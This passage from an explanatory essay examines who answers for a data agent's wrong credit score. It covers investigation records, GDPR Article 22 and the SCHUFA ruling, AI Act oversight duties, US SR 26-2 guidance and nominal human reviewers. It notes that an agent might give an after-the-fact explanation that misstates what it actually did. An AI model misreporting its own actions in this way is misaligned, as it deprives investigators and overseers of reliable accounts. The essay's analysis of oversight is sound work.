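| The data version | What both tables contained that night, before any corrections |
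| The code | Which table the query read and how it counted |
| The permissions | Who let the agent read that table and release scores |
| The model and harness versions | Whether the mistake began with an update |
| The approvals | Who approved the scoring method, and what they had seen |

The investigator can use the saved code and data to reproduce the score of 560, then substitute the right table and get 640. This shows that Clara was refused the loan because of the error. If the corrected score had been 590, the bank would have refused her anyway. The agency can also use these records to find other victims by recalculating every score that used the faulty query.

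Running the agent again is a poor way to investigate a wrong result, because the agent might choose the right table this time, and the data or the model may have changed since the original run.

The investigator also cannot rely on the agent's own account, because the agent would write it afterwards, as happened with the PocketOS "confession". If asked about Clara's score, the agent might say it counted her unpaid bills because a sensible scoring method would do so, even if it did not. Its answer can suggest where to look, but the investigator needs the query log to establish which table the agent read.

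Zhu and colleagues include provenance tracing among the abilities a data agent needs. But the harness should write any provenance record used in an investigation and store it where the agent can't change it. The harness should also save the table descriptions the agent read. If one of them described payment attempts as "missed payments", the data team's documentation caused at least part of the error.

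### When producing a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A credit agency could argue that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its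 clients made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't have the information. The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency, not just on the lender.

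Clara's bank refuses everyone who scores below 600, so her score would almost certainly count as a decision. The ruling is less clear about a bank that weighs the score against income and savings and often lends to people with low scores.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions, even if the person never objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, has their explicit consent, or is authorised by a law that includes safeguards. The German court seriously doubted whether its national law qualified, because that law regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

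An unreviewed score can therefore be lawful. A company that relies on one of these exceptions can skip review before the decision, but it needs someone who can reconsider the decision afterwards. That person will need much the same records as the investigator. Without those records, if Clara said that she had paid every bill, the agency could not find out why its score did not reflect that.

The EU is negotiating wider changes to the GDPR. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only after the European Parliament had agreed its own. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

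### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and other listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

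If a private company puts a scoring agent into service before December 2027, the duties apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override a result and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

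Under these rules, the credit agency could release individual scores without review, provided that people monitor the system and can overrule or stop it. An L4 agent, which by definition has no supervisor, wouldn't meet that standard. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act also requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

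A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure they are relevant to the system's purpose, and the table of card attempts in Clara's case is a poor measure of unpaid bills. The deployer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using a credit-scoring system, and tell people that it is using one to make decisions about them. A bank that only buys the finished score may not count as a deployer, since the agency runs the system, but the GDPR still covers the bank's use of Clara's data.

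The vendor may have fewer duties than the agency expects. If the vendor sells the agent for general data work and the agency turns it into a credit-scoring system, the agency becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. The vendor must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product may not be turned into a high-risk system. A separate provision requires providers and the suppliers of their tools and models to agree in writing on the information and access needed for compliance, so the agency should settle this before it calculates any scores.

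Providers and deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. Six months would probably be too short for credit disputes. OQ, for example, complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so the agency can't store everything forever. It could keep the inputs and code behind each score for as long as people can realistically dispute that score, without keeping a nightly copy of the whole database.

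### Guidance for American banks

Clara's case would look different at a large bank in the United States. In April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Lending laws remain binding.

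The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. It also advises banks to define who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. Banks still need to validate a model they buy from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

SR 26-2 covers statistical models, including the kind banks have long used for credit scoring. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for those systems. If a bank used an agent to prepare data for a conventional scoring model and the agent chose the wrong table, the guidance would cover the model but not the agent. A careful validator might still find the mistake, since testing a model includes assessing the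 quality and relevance of its inputs.

The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including agentic ones, according to the accounting firm KPMG. They had not yet issued that request in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Decisions about people and internal reports

Most of these rules don't apply to a monthly churn report, which gives a figure for a whole group and doesn't involve a decision about any individual customer.

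| Rule | Status | Clara's credit score | A monthly churn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, accuracy and accountability | Binding | Applies | Applies to the personal data used |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Applies if the lender relies strongly on the score | Doesn't apply |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, from December 2027 | Apply, with exceptions for older systems | Don't apply |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance for US banks | Covers a statistical scoring model but not an agent | Doesn't cover simple arithmetic |

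A result can move from one column to the other when its use changes. Suppose the subscription company's agent counts complaints for each member of the support staff. The count is fairly harmless when managers use it to plan training for the whole team. If they have the agent use it to evaluate individuals and decide whom to dismiss, the AI Act's rules on employment apply. The query may be the same in both cases, so the data team can't tell from the SQL which rules it has to follow. Somebody has to record what each result is for and check again when another department starts using it.

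### Whether responsibility can pass to an agent

Zhu and colleagues describe their scale as a gradual transfer of "dominance and responsibility" from people to data agents. At L4, they write, "Humans delegate full responsibility and become onlookers." In Luo and colleagues' account, "primary responsibility" shifts to the agent earlier, at L3.

Under EU law, the agency can let the agent choose tables and calculate scores, but it remains the controller and can't excuse a wrong score by saying that no employee was involved. This makes practical sense because software can't compensate Clara or pay a fine. If responsibility passed to the agent, she would have nobody to claim from, and the agency would have less reason to prevent further mistakes.

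The two positions conflict less if "responsibility" on the scale means only responsibility for doing the work. An employer can make an accountant responsible for the tax return and still owe the tax. Some of the survey supports this reading, since it discusses liability only for the operator and the vendor, which are both people or organisations. But it also raises the question of who "assumes accountability for the task" and describes future agents as "accountable", which suggests a stronger meaning. It would be clearer to grade how much work the agent does and state separately which organisation answers for it.

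A company might try to satisfy both by naming a reviewer. Suppose the credit agency produces 2,000 new scores a day and assigns one employee to approve them all. She has about 14 seconds per score in an eight-hour day and needs her manager's permission to hold one back, so she would have approved Clara's 560.

This arrangement meets neither L3 on the scale, which requires real supervision, nor L4, which requires an agent reliable enough to work without it. It would also fail the AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support, and the reviewer lacks the standing needed for effective challenge. The CJEU hasn't ruled on a reviewer like her, but when it judged SCHUFA's scores, it considered how far they determined the outcome, even though the banks formally made the decisions. The agency would be unwise to expect her signature to take its scores outside Article 22. Her approvals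 could also make an investigation harder, because the records would make it look as if somebody had checked each score.

The agency would do better to give the reviewer fewer scores to check and the authority to stop a whole batch. She could review only scores that have changed by more than 50 points since the previous month, and see the query behind each one. If 20 scores a day normally change that much, she has 24 minutes for each. On the night the agent chose the wrong table, several hundred scores might have changed that much, including Clara's, and the reviewer could have stopped the batch before any bank received it.
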